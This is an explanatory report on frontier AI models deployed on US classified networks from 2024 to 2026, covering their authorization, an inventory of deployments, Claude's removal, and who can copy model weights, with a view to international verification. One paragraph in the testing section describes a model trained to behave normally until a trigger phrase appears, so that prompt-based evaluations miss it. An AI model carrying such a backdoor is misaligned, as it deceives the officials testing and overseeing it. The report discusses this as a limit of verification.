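# Frontier AI model weights on classified government networks, 2024 to 2026: the deployments and what an international agency could observe

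## Model weights, classified networks and what an inspector would want to know

Since 2024 the United States has been running commercial frontier AI models, trained by companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, on its classified networks. These networks are approved for secret or top secret information and separated from the public internet. "Frontier" here means general-purpose models that were at or near the best available when the government adopted them. In May 2026 the Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, announced deals in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* with eight companies to deploy AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use".

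Checking a claim about these deployments means looking for a computer file on a machine that outsiders cannot reach. Several organisations each know something different about that file.

### Weights

A modern AI model is a network of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit acts on the next (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A model's weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model.

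Training sets a model's weights. In the first and largest stage, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour at a small fraction of that cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek whose fine-tuning reportedly cost about $10,000, and some researchers have fine-tuned models with as few as 1,000 training examples. An organisation that has a frontier model's weights can therefore quite easily afford to alter the model, even if it could never have trained one.

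Running a model, which engineers call inference, leaves the weights unchanged. The computer reads the weights, combines them with the user's text and produces an answer.

That last point came up in court in 2026. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop two restrictions on military use. An under secretary had written that Claude, Anthropic's model, might "drift" and degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. The judge found nothing to support this. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) accepts Anthropic's unrebutted evidence that a deployed model cannot change on its own and can be updated only by training a new model to replace it.

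A product can behave differently from one week to the next while its weights stay the same. ChatGPT, for example, combines one or more models with a chat window, filters, web access and other software. Removing a filter or connecting a new database changes what the user gets.

Copying a weights file leaves the original complete, with no record in it of the copying. The storage system may log that the file was read, but whoever runs the machine controls that log. Weights are often compared to nuclear material, which differs because theft reduces the stock. If someone takes a kilogram of plutonium from a store, the store is a kilogram short, and an accountant can in principle find the shortfall.

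Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these open weights can end up on a classified network without the developer knowing. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, points out that developers who publish weights can no longer control or see what users do with them, and cannot withdraw access later.

### Levels, networks and air gaps

The US government has three main levels for sensitive information: confidential, secret and top secret, according to the German broadcaster DW. The Pentagon uses a second scale for cloud computing, called impact levels, based on the kind of information a cloud will hold and the harm that a leak, corruption or outage would cause. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) maintains this scale, and its *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) sets out four levels. The numbering skips 1 and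 3 because DISA dropped those levels from an older version, according to FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*.

| Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| IL2 | Unclassified information that is not under special controls |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information |
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs extra protection, including unclassified national security systems |
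| IL6 | Classified information up to secret |
| Top secret systems | Outside DISA's public scale; intelligence systems come under the directive ICD 503 |

The first thing to check in any news of a military AI deployment is the classification level. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to its approved tools in August 2026. The approval was for unclassified work, so it is not evidence for or against deployment on secret networks.

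The May 2026 agreements cover "IL6 and IL7", but DISA's public guide stops at IL6 and leaves missions above secret to other Pentagon policies. An earlier edition had a section on clouds above secret, but DISA removed it "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to its *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* notes that the next level up is not specified. Because IL6 covers information up to secret, IL7 presumably means top secret or something at least as restricted.

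ICD 503 is a directive, not a level, and it governs how US intelligence agencies decide whether an information system, such as a top secret cloud, is safe enough to operate. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) signed the current version, *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, on 25 October 2024. The directive calls this decision an authorization and defines it as an official acceptance of a defined level of risk, for a particular system, at a particular level of security, in a specific environment. The official who makes the decision must be a government employee and can approve the system, approve it with conditions or refuse. The official must evaluate the system afresh on each "fabric", so approval for a secret network does not carry over to a top secret one.

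The Pentagon authorizes the use of cloud services up to IL6 in two steps. DISA gives the service a provisional authorization, and the programme manager who wants to use it must then obtain an authority to operate for the particular application.

A Microsoft executive announced in April 2025 that Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, was authorized at every US classification level. It received authorization for IL4 and IL5 in September 2024, then for IL6 and top secret early in 2025 (Phillips (2025), *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels*). Authorization allowed customers to run the models at those levels but doesn't show that any did. Phillips also named the software contractor Palantir as an early adopter on the secret and top secret clouds, which is better evidence of use, though it comes from the vendor.

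Two networks carry most of this traffic. SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, links the Pentagon and the State Department. It handles information classified up to secret and has email and web pages much like the ordinary internet. A deputy director of the Defense Information Systems Agency told Demarest (2022), in *Pentagon's secret communications network to get upgrade from Booz Allen*, that the "fight" is fought on SIPRNet. JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, provides the same services for top secret material, mainly to the intelligence agencies.

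Both sit behind an air gap, meaning they have no connection to the internet. But the air-gapped clouds that host AI models are still part of larger networks. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes an IL6 cloud as a closed, self-contained enclave of SIPRNet that connects only to SIPRNet, which itself reaches a great many places. A single installation can therefore serve users at many sites, and different federal agencies may share the same machines, separated only by software. On the intelligence side, ODNI directs agencies to permit connections between their authorized systems and those of the Pentagon, other federal bodies and foreign partners, subject to common standards.

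Air-gapped machines can be outside a military base. DISA's rules allow a company to run an IL6 cloud in its own building if the building is approved for classified work and the processing stays in US territory or somewhere else under US jurisdiction. People can carry data across an air gap. Authorized users were responsible for most of the publicly known compromises of JWICS, and new model weights also have to be brought across the gap.

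### Who holds what

Five parties each hold something an inspector would want to know about. The developer trained the model and keeps the original weights and the training records. The host, which may be a cloud company, a contractor or a government body, holds the machines and the working copies of the weights on them. The integrator builds the model into its own software and holds that software and any records it produces. The authorizing official holds the security assessments and can refuse approval. The user, who might be one analyst or a whole command, has the prompts and answers and knows what they were for.

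US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since November 2024 through a partnership with Palantir, the integrator, according to the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. By August 2026 it was undisputed that Anthropic's part in deploying models on Pentagon systems ended when it provided the model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor. This is the handover, when the developer passes the weights to the host. In a later decision in the same case, the court found that after the handover, cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model themselves before approving it for operations.

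An organisation can be both a developer and a cloud company, as Google is. A host does not necessarily know much about what it is hosting, because DISA requires that Pentagon customers be able to encrypt their stored data with keys that only the Pentagon controls.

### Four questions

An inspector would want to know which model it is, how many copies there are and where, whether anyone has changed it since handover, and what it is for. Journalists and legislators have much the same questions.

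A product name is a poor guide to which model an agency is using, because newspaper readers may see different models called simply "Claude". In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude was refusing some of its prompts, and government lawyers later cited this against Anthropic. But the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, while the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a separate set of models for national security customers, with different safeguards.

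Microsoft's secret cloud runs in three regions more than 500 miles apart, so that a disaster in one does not stop the others. An inspector would want to know whether a model authorized for that cloud is stored in one region or all three, and how many copies each region holds. Microsoft does not give the number of copies, and an authorization would not include it.

Whether the deployed weights differ from those the developer delivered depends on who tuned them and when. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the Pentagon was beginning to deploy "military-tuned frontier AI models". If the developers tuned the models before handover, the files on the network may well be the ones they delivered. If the Pentagon or a contractor tuned them afterwards, the developer's own safety tests were run on a different version of the model.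 Phillips lists a service with tools to retrain and redeploy models among those authorized on Microsoft's air-gapped secret and top secret clouds, but this does not show that anyone has retrained a frontier model there.

Use is the hardest of the four to establish because running a model leaves its weights unchanged. Even a perfect examination of the file would not show how anyone had used it. The evidence is in prompts, logs and people's memories. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that this was a purely contractual limit, which Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. The company had no direct view of how the Pentagon used the model, so if an official had declared that nobody had broken the terms, Anthropic could not have confirmed it from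 its own records.

No international agency is responsible for answering these questions today. The argument for creating one is that a state considering limits on its own AI would reasonably want evidence that other states were keeping to the rules too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a state acting alone might weaken its own industry and still face the same hazards from other states' systems. The paper also warns that some kinds of check would miss large deployments that are not public, including systems for cyber attack, and models on classified networks are among the least public deployments.

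*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that monitoring every copy of a deployed model is critical to many policy goals but difficult, because the monitor must first know about all the copies. One approach it considers promising is to lock the weights inside a data center with strong security and monitor the data center closely. Classified clouds already have strong security, but that security is meant to keep out outsiders, including international inspectors.

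How much this matters would depend on what an agreement forbade. If it capped training, an inspector would have little reason to care how an analyst used an old model, but good reason to ask about fine-tuning on air-gapped networks. If it banned a particular military use, the exact version of the model might hardly matter, and the inspector would need the prompts and logs, which are the records a government is least willing to show.

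## Which models have been placed on which networks

The first publicly known deployment was in May 2024, when Microsoft installed OpenAI's GPT-4 in a top secret cloud. Anthropic's Claude became available on a secret-level network that November and became the model the Pentagon relied on. By October 2026, the Pentagon had withdrawn Claude, and military users had moved to OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

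Most of what outsiders know about these deployments comes from company announcements, officials' remarks to reporters and Anthropic's lawsuits against the government. People use much the same words for different stages of a deployment. A company may sign an agreement long before it installs anything, and may install a model months before the government authorizes it. An authorized model may then go unused. Anyone compiling an inventory has to decide which stage the evidence supports for each entry.

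### OpenAI's models in Microsoft's clouds

On 7 May 2024 Microsoft announced that it had put GPT-4 into its air-gapped top secret cloud for the Pentagon. Officials would be able to use the model once the government had accredited, or authorized, it, according to DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024). However, William Chappell, a chief technology officer at Microsoft, said in an interview that the tools were "now available" for top secret uses, though he would not predict when accreditation would come, because "the government has a say".

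Chappell presumably meant that the model was installed and working, since he also said it would write code and answer questions. His remarks are good evidence that the weights were on the machines, but no evidence that an analyst had used the model to process a classified document.

The authorization took about eight months. Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (16 January 2025) announced that Azure OpenAI Service and 25 other products could operate in the top secret cloud under ICD 503. An agency may have run a limited trial during those months, since the directive allows approval with conditions, but Microsoft did not mention one.

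The IL6 authorization followed in early February, but Microsoft did not announce it until 16 April. Anyone relying on Microsoft's announcements would have learned of the approval about ten weeks late. Washington Technology's *Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* gives the same February date but draws on Microsoft's blog post, so the two count as one source.

The top secret approval could come before the secret one because different authorities grant them, and neither has to wait for the other.

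There is little evidence that anyone used OpenAI's models on these clouds. The best evidence is Phillips's statement, mentioned earlier, that Palantir was an early adopter on both the secret and the top secret cloud. Phillips also described a project by Microsoft and the start-up Scale AI to build planning tools for the US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. The tools would summarise large volumes of information and draft operations plans. That sounds like work for a language model on a classified network, but Phillips didn't name the model or the network, so the project can't be counted as a deployment.

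### Claude through Palantir and Amazon

In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced that US intelligence and defense agencies would get access to the "Claude 3 and 3.5 family of models". Anthropic supplied the models, Palantir built them into its AI Platform and hosted them in its own IL6 environment, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) provided the underlying cloud.

Palantir's environment and the Amazon service that ran the models already had IL6 accreditation, which probably explains why Claude did not go through the long public wait that GPT-4 had. Microsoft also had a top secret cloud, but it still needed approval for the service that would offer GPT-4 inside it.

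The announcement alone is limited evidence that Claude was already running at IL6. The companies wrote that Claude had become accessible within Palantir's platform "earlier this month", but Palantir also sells that platform to ordinary businesses, and the companies' only example was an American insurer's underwriting process. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* used the future tense for IL6, reporting that Claude "will be available" there.

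Better evidence came nearly two years later, from the lawsuit. The US District Court for the Northern District of California listed among the undisputed facts that intelligence and defense agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and that the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The government, as the opposing party, knew what was on its own networks and could have contested these statements if they were false. The court did not give a classification level for either use, so the IL6 detail still depends on the companies' statements.

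Anthropic received several other approvals in this period that do not by themselves show a classified deployment. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon gave the company a top secret facility clearance, which allowed it to support classified projects but did not authorize any model. In June 2025 Claude received authorization for IL4 and IL5, which are unclassified levels, seven months after it became available at IL6 through Palantir. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government, but the agreement does not show that any particular customer accepted the offer.

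The most specific public claim about use concerns the raid on Venezuela on 3 January 2026, in which US special forces captured Nicolás Maduro. Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* recounts a Wall Street Journal report that the forces used Claude during the raid through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. An Anthropic executive then asked Palantir whether Claude had been used.

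The court record supports part of this story. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, stated in a declaration that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor about the technology's use during an operation. Neither side disputed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon the company did not object to that use. Both sides therefore treated the use as real. The court's account does not identify the operation or describe what Claude did in it.

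### Four contracts in July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to CDAO (2025), the awards were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with little direction. The government can spend up to $200 million under each award, but may spend far less.

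CDAO said Pentagon staff could already access commercial models through several platforms, including an Army workspace for language models and the Maven Smart System, Palantir's data platform for the military. It did not say which models were available on which platforms, and it did not mention classified networks.

Four companies received these awards in July 2025, but apparently only one of them, Anthropic, already had a model on the military's classified networks. Scientific American reported in February 2026 that tools from OpenAI, Google and xAI were not yet running on those networks.

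### The agreements of 2026

OpenAI announced on 27 February 2026 that it had agreed to deploy its models on the military's classified network, within hours of the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, Scientific American reported. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Anthropic's Claude across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

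On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX (xAI's parent company). Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) described the companies' AI as approved for IL6 and IL7. But DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether all eight had full authorization, and Pentagon spokespeople did not answer the outlet's questions.

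DefenseScoop's caution seems right. The Pentagon wrote that the companies "will provide resources to deploy" their products, which describes an intention. A spokesperson also told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were on contract while others were still finalizing the details. It seems unlikely that a company without a finished contract had a model authorized and running. The Pentagon did not say when the models would arrive or how much it was paying.

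The eight companies do not necessarily supply eight different models. Michael sorted them into open-source developers, proprietary developers and infrastructure companies, and gave Microsoft and AWS as examples of the last group. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, so the entries for Microsoft and OpenAI could refer to the same weights. AWS had been hosting Claude on its cloud.

Evidence that OpenAI's and xAI's models were in use came in September. Vincent reported that Michael told reporters military staff working in Maven had seen newer versions of ChatGPT and liked them "a lot better than Anthropic", and had found Grok much faster than either. Michael was describing the replacement of Claude on classified systems, so this is reasonable evidence that both models were running on at least one of them. He had a strong incentive to praise the replacements, but this casts more doubt on his comparison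 than on the models' presence. He gave no similar account of Google's Gemini, which he mentioned only as an example of a model that might have fallen behind.

### GenAI.mil is a different system

Much of the news about military chatbots concerns GenAI.mil, an unclassified (IL5) portal that the Pentagon launched in December 2025 for its staff and contractors. Gemini was available from the start, and the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

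The models available on the GenAI.mil portal have not reliably matched those on the classified networks. Claude was in classified use for more than a year but was never added to the portal, because the dispute with the Pentagon ended the plan to add it. Gemini was on the portal for months while Google, according to Scientific American, had nothing running on classified networks.

The Pentagon added to the confusion in its May 2026 release about classified networks, which said that more than 1.3 million staff had used "the platform" in five months. That platform was GenAI.mil, which runs on unclassified networks, but a hurried reader could conclude that over a million people were using frontier models on secret networks.

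Models on GenAI.mil are currently on an unclassified network, but that may change. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reports that Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's digital and AI office, spoke of extending the portal to IL6 and IL7 with additional models. If that happens, knowing that a model is on GenAI.mil will no longer be enough to tell which network it is on.

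### The removal of Claude

On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions on military use, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, including Claude. Agencies that depended on them, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase them out. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department's components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, a period that ended on 1 September.

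The Marine Corps had already decided by 20 March not to use Claude in Maven, according to Colonel Arlon Smith in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026). But in May Federal News Network reported that military users had been slow to give up Anthropic's tools and that many in government considered them better than the competition.

On 10 September, nine days after the 180-day period expired, Michael said the transition was "about 90%" complete and that he expected to finish by the end of the month. He said all the Maven and other Palantir work had moved "months ago". If the Pentagon was still testing replacements in early June, the Maven switch probably happened in June or July.

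It is unclear whether the 90% referred to systems, users, contracts or the volume of work, and the remaining tenth may have been trivial or the hardest part. Michael was also talking about work moving from one model to another. Claude's weights can remain on a disk after a system switches to ChatGPT, so the figure is weak evidence of how many copies were left.

Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026), published on 20 October, reported that the Pentagon had withdrawn Claude more than a month after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's deadline, and that nobody had explained the delay. Hegseth had allowed six months from 27 February, so the withdrawal came no earlier than the last days of September. That is consistent with Michael's forecast or a short delay beyond it.

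On 27 August, the district court in California ruled that the government's measures against Anthropic were unlawful, but it left the Pentagon free to choose its own suppliers. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's challenge to a designation under a second statute. The company asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Claude could therefore return to the Pentagon's networks, but that would require a further ruling or a change of policy.

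Despite the removal, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cyber security abilities. Breaking Defense mentioned this in May, and the California court cited news reports from around April that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it. Neither source identified the network. It is unclear whether Michael's 90% included the NSA. Anthropic weights may therefore remain somewhere in the department, despite the claim that the Pentagon has removed Claude.

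Agencies outside the Pentagon issued similar orders, and an order to stop using a model suggests that someone was using it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's model, Claude. Claude was evidently in use somewhere in that work, but the order does not show whether it was on a classified machine.

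### The inventory

The table below covers only the Pentagon and the US intelligence agencies. It leaves out the nuclear laboratories, such as Los Alamos, and anything that Britain, France, NATO or China may have installed. The last column gives the strongest claim the evidence supports.

| Date | Model | Developer | Host | Level | Source | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
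| May 2024 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | Microsoft | Top secret | DefenseScoop | Installed, not yet authorized |
| November 2024 | Claude 3 and 3.5 | Anthropic | Palantir, on AWS | IL6 | Anthropic and Palantir; US District Court | In use by agencies in 2024; level from the companies |
| January 2025 | Azure OpenAI Service, "such as GPT4-o" | OpenAI | Microsoft | Top secret (ICD 503) | Microsoft | Authorized |
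| February 2025, announced in April | Azure OpenAI Service, version not given | OpenAI | Microsoft | IL6 | Phillips | Authorized; some use by Palantir, according to the vendor |
| March 2025 | Claude Gov | Anthropic | Partner platforms | Not given | US District Court | In use |
| July 2025 | Not given | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Not given | Not given | CDAO | Contracts awarded |
| February 2026 | Not given | OpenAI | Not given | Classified | Scientific American | Agreement announced |
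| April 2026 | Mythos | Anthropic | Not given | Not given | Breaking Defense; US District Court | Reported use at the NSA |
| May 2026 | Not given | Eight companies, including hosts | Not given | IL6 and IL7 | DefenseScoop; Breaking Defense | Agreements announced, some contracts unfinished |
| By September 2026 | ChatGPT and Grok | OpenAI, xAI | Palantir (Maven) | Classified | Vincent | In use, according to Michael |
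| By October 2026 | Claude | Anthropic | Palantir and others | Classified | Vincent; Qué! | Withdrawn from use |

### Was Claude the first, or the only one?

In the top rows of the table, GPT-4 appears six months before Claude, and Azure OpenAI Service has approval at every level by early 2025. These entries are hard to reconcile with the frequent claims that Claude was the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems and that it was the only one until 2026.

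In November 2024 Palantir said it was the first industry partner to bring Claude to classified environments, which does not rule out earlier deployments of other models. By February 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson was describing Claude as the first model used on classified networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). Federal News Network later wrote that Anthropic was the first AI company to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified systems, and Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser, said much the same to DefenseScoop. Scientific American wrote only that Claude was the first "by public accounts".

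Whether Claude was first depends on whether the claim is about installation, authorization or use. GPT-4 was clearly installed first, by about six months. But Claude was installed in an already accredited environment, about two months before Azure OpenAI Service received its top secret authorization. The evidence of use is also earlier for Claude. Agencies were using it in 2024, while the first sign of anyone using OpenAI's models on a classified cloud is Phillips's remark about Palantir in April 2025. The spokesperson said "used", which was correct on the public evidence. The qualification "by public accounts" is still worth keeping, because an intelligence agency that had quietly tried GPT-4 in the summer of 2024 would be unlikely to have announced it.

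The claim that Claude was the only model on classified networks is harder to defend. Michael said in September 2026 that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", and Scientific American reported in February 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI were not on the military's classified networks. But Phillips had already named Palantir as an early adopter of OpenAI's models on two classified clouds.

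There are several ways to reconcile these accounts. Palantir may have been serving intelligence agencies, and people who talk about "the military's networks" may not have been thinking of those. It may have connected the OpenAI service and found that its customers preferred Claude. "Early adopter" in a vendor's blog post may mean little more than that Palantir had signed up. Or reporters may have been counting developers and overlooking resellers. OpenAI announced its own classified agreement only in February 2026, but Microsoft had been selling OpenAI's models to the government since long before then.

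The public evidence doesn't show which of these accounts is right. Michael's remark is the easiest to reconcile with the others, because the Pentagon could have relied on one model while having others installed, and he was arguing for buying from several suppliers. So it is fair to say that Claude was the only frontier model the Pentagon depended on before 2026. The stronger claim that no other frontier model was on its classified networks is unproven and rather doubtful. A count of copies of weights would include an unused model in a top secret cloud.

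### Names that cover several models

Few of the sources identify a model precisely enough for an inspector. In January 2025, the government authorized Azure OpenAI Service, which gives customers access to several models. Microsoft said only that these included ones "such as GPT4-o". Its 2024 announcement had been about GPT-4, an older model. It is unclear from the authorization whether GPT-4 was still available in January alongside the newer model or had been replaced by it.

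Microsoft received approval on the same day for Azure Machine Learning, which lets customers in the top secret cloud run open models or bring in their own language models. An agency could therefore be running a model there that neither Microsoft nor the model's developer has announced, and a complete list of the products authorized for that cloud would not show which models are on it.

The company name associated with Grok also varies, so a search for any one name would miss part of the record. The Pentagon's May 2026 list includes SpaceX where a reader looking for Grok would expect xAI. Vincent credited Grok to "Starshield AI" in August and to xAI in September.

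The name "Claude" has referred to at least two sets of weights on government systems, and probably more. Palantir began with the Claude 3 and 3.5 family, and the Pentagon later used Claude Gov, which the court described as "dedicated models", in the plural. A deployed model can only be replaced, so somebody had to bring in a new set of weights for each new version of Claude on a classified network.

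## How weights are brought in, replaced and removed

Putting a new model on a classified network means copying large files, which is quick. Testing the model, approving it and connecting other software to it can take months, and these steps produce most of the records that an inspector might ask for.

Much of what is public about the procedure comes from Anthropic's lawsuits. The US District Court for the Northern District of California based most of its account on one declaration from Anthropic's side, and the government did not dispute the main points. The news site AIChief reports that Ramasamy, an Anthropic executive, gave sworn evidence about deploying Claude on an air-gapped system run by a contractor. He had earlier spent six years at Amazon Web Services overseeing AI deployments for government clients, some of them classified. His evidence covers only Anthropic's models, and the route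 for OpenAI's or Google's may differ. Vincent notes that suppliers and deployment methods vary from one Pentagon workspace to another.

### From the developer to the user

The developer starts by choosing a version to release. For the Pentagon, Anthropic made Claude Gov, which it trained to work with classified material that an ordinary Claude might refuse to handle, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). Some of the differences between the military and commercial models are therefore in the weights before Anthropic hands them over.

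Along with the weights, the host needs a description of the model's structure and software to run it. Engineers who send large files usually also send a hash, a short string of characters computed from the file that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The host computes the hash again when the file arrives and compares the two. A developer that kept the hash of every version it delivered would have a compact record of exactly what it had sent.

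Each time Anthropic supplies a new Claude model, the cloud provider and the Pentagon both run security tests and their own evaluations before the model is approved for operations. The evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real work, then compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these evaluations, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

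How much this testing would catch is disputed. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic included a fear of hidden biases and backdoors in the model. The California court pointed out that the government had never explained in its record why testing before deployment would miss them. That criticism is fair, but testing by prompts has a limit. Someone can train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in a prompt, and evaluators who never try the phrase will see nothing wrong. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, so the same limit applies to the models that replaced it. The federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon, and its majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds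 Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

Then an official authorizes the system, which is usually a cloud service or an application with the model as one component. When the government authorized Azure OpenAI Service, for instance, it approved a service through which Microsoft could offer several models. Approving each new Claude model for operations is a separate decision. An inspector who asked only for authorizations could therefore receive a complete and accurate set of documents that doesn't mention any model version.

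The files have to cross the air gap, and there are two common ways to move data onto a classified network. An authorized person can copy the files to a drive, scan it for malicious software and carry it to a machine on the other side. Alternatively, a one-way transfer device can pass data from the less secret network to the more secret one while physically or logically blocking the return path. Anthropic and Palantir did not say in their 2024 announcement which method they used for Claude.

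Both methods make it easier to bring weights in than to take them out. A drive plugged into a secret system normally becomes secret itself, so its owner cannot simply remove it. This gives the developer some protection, because a contractor who wanted to steal the weights would have to get them past the same controls that protect the secrets. The developer also cannot expect to get its files back when a contract ends.

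Weights can be moved onto a classified network before the model is authorized for use there. Microsoft had GPT-4 installed in its top secret cloud for about eight months before it received approval. Some tests probably have to take place on the classified network too, because evaluators cannot try a model on secret documents anywhere else. A list of approved models will therefore omit any that are on the network for testing and any that failed the tests but were never deleted.

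Claude ran through Amazon SageMaker, which Anthropic and Palantir called a "fully managed service". In a managed service, once a model is approved, the host loads the weights onto its servers, keeps the servers running and adds more when demand rises. The customer's software sends text to the model and gets text back. An analyst can use the model without being able to open the weights file, and probably without knowing which building it is in.

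In the last step, an integrator connects its own software to the model. Palantir linked Claude to its AI Platform so that users could apply the model to data already in Palantir's system. This requires a programming interface, which lets one program call another, and a chat window is not enough. In September 2026, an official complained to Vincent that the unclassified GenAI.mil portal had no such interface, so the official could not build agents on it.

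Each of these steps leaves records. In the table, "probably" marks an inference from how organisations normally handle such records.

| Step | Record | Who holds it | Classified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Version delivered, date, recipient, perhaps a hash | Developer and host | Probably not, but commercially confidential |
| Testing | Prompts, answers, scores, feedback to the developer | Host and Pentagon; the developer has the feedback | Probably, if the prompts imitate secret work |
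| Authorization of a cloud service | Provisional authorization letter | DISA | Not public; customers must ask DISA |
| Authorization of an application | Security assessment and authority to operate | The programme and the authorizing official | Probably |
| Crossing the air gap | Transfer log with file names, sizes and the person responsible | Host or network operator | Probably |
| Serving | Which version ran on which machines; prompts and answers; for Claude Gov, risk scores for prompts | Host and Pentagon | Yes, where the prompts are |
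| Integration | Settings and records of calls to the model | Integrator | Probably |

The release record is likely to be the least secret of these records and the most precise about the model's identity. The serving records would be the best evidence of where the copies are. An inspector would need both to show that the file running in a particular region is the one the developer delivered, but no single organisation necessarily has both. As the next section explains, the developer has very little information of its own about what happens after the handover.

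### Who can copy the files

Whoever administers the machines can copy the weights most easily, and who that is depends on how the government hosts the model. It has at least three options: a cloud company's classified region, a sealed system on its own premises, or one of its supercomputers.

A classified region is a set of data centers that a cloud company runs only for government customers with secret work. According to Microsoft, a secret cloud's entire infrastructure must be dedicated to this purpose, and its provider must be under contract to the Pentagon or another federal agency. Administrators' controls must also sit inside the closed enclave, so an engineer cannot manage the machines from an ordinary office network. US citizens with security clearances operate Microsoft's secret cloud.

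The cloud company's own cleared administrators are therefore the people best placed to copy weights in such a region. Government users mostly reach the model through the managed service and never handle the weight file. Customers can encrypt their stored data with their own keys, but this encryption does not necessarily cover the model, which the host supplies and must decrypt to run.

Claude's arrangement was more complicated because Palantir hosted the model on a cloud that Amazon ran. Administrators at either company might have been able to reach the files, depending on how the two divided the work. Their announcement does not describe that division. An inspector would need to see the access permissions, because the contract might list only one host even if staff at both companies could read the disk.

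The second option is a sealed system on government premises. Google sells an air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud, racks of hardware that run Google's cloud software in the customer's building without a connection to Google or the internet. Google has offered its Gemini models on it since 2025. The customer can operate the system or hire Google or another company to do it. According to MeriTalk, Emil Michael said in June 2026 that the department was deploying Gemini on classified networks, but MeriTalk did not specify whether the department was using this product.

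With a system like this, the government physically holds the drives and can unplug or clone one without the developer's help. The developer's main protection is encryption. Some recent accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, have a mode that keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside protected hardware. Google and Nvidia have promoted this mode for running Gemini on customers' premises. If it works as intended, the weights on a cloned drive can't be used without the key, so the number of usable copies depends on who can release keys. But a government that insists on controlling its own system may well insist on controlling the keys too.

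The third option is a government supercomputer. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Anthropic has said it was the first frontier AI company to deploy models at the National Laboratories, but gave no details of the hosting. A laboratory can use a model through another organization's cloud, so this statement is not evidence that Claude's weights are on a laboratory's machines.

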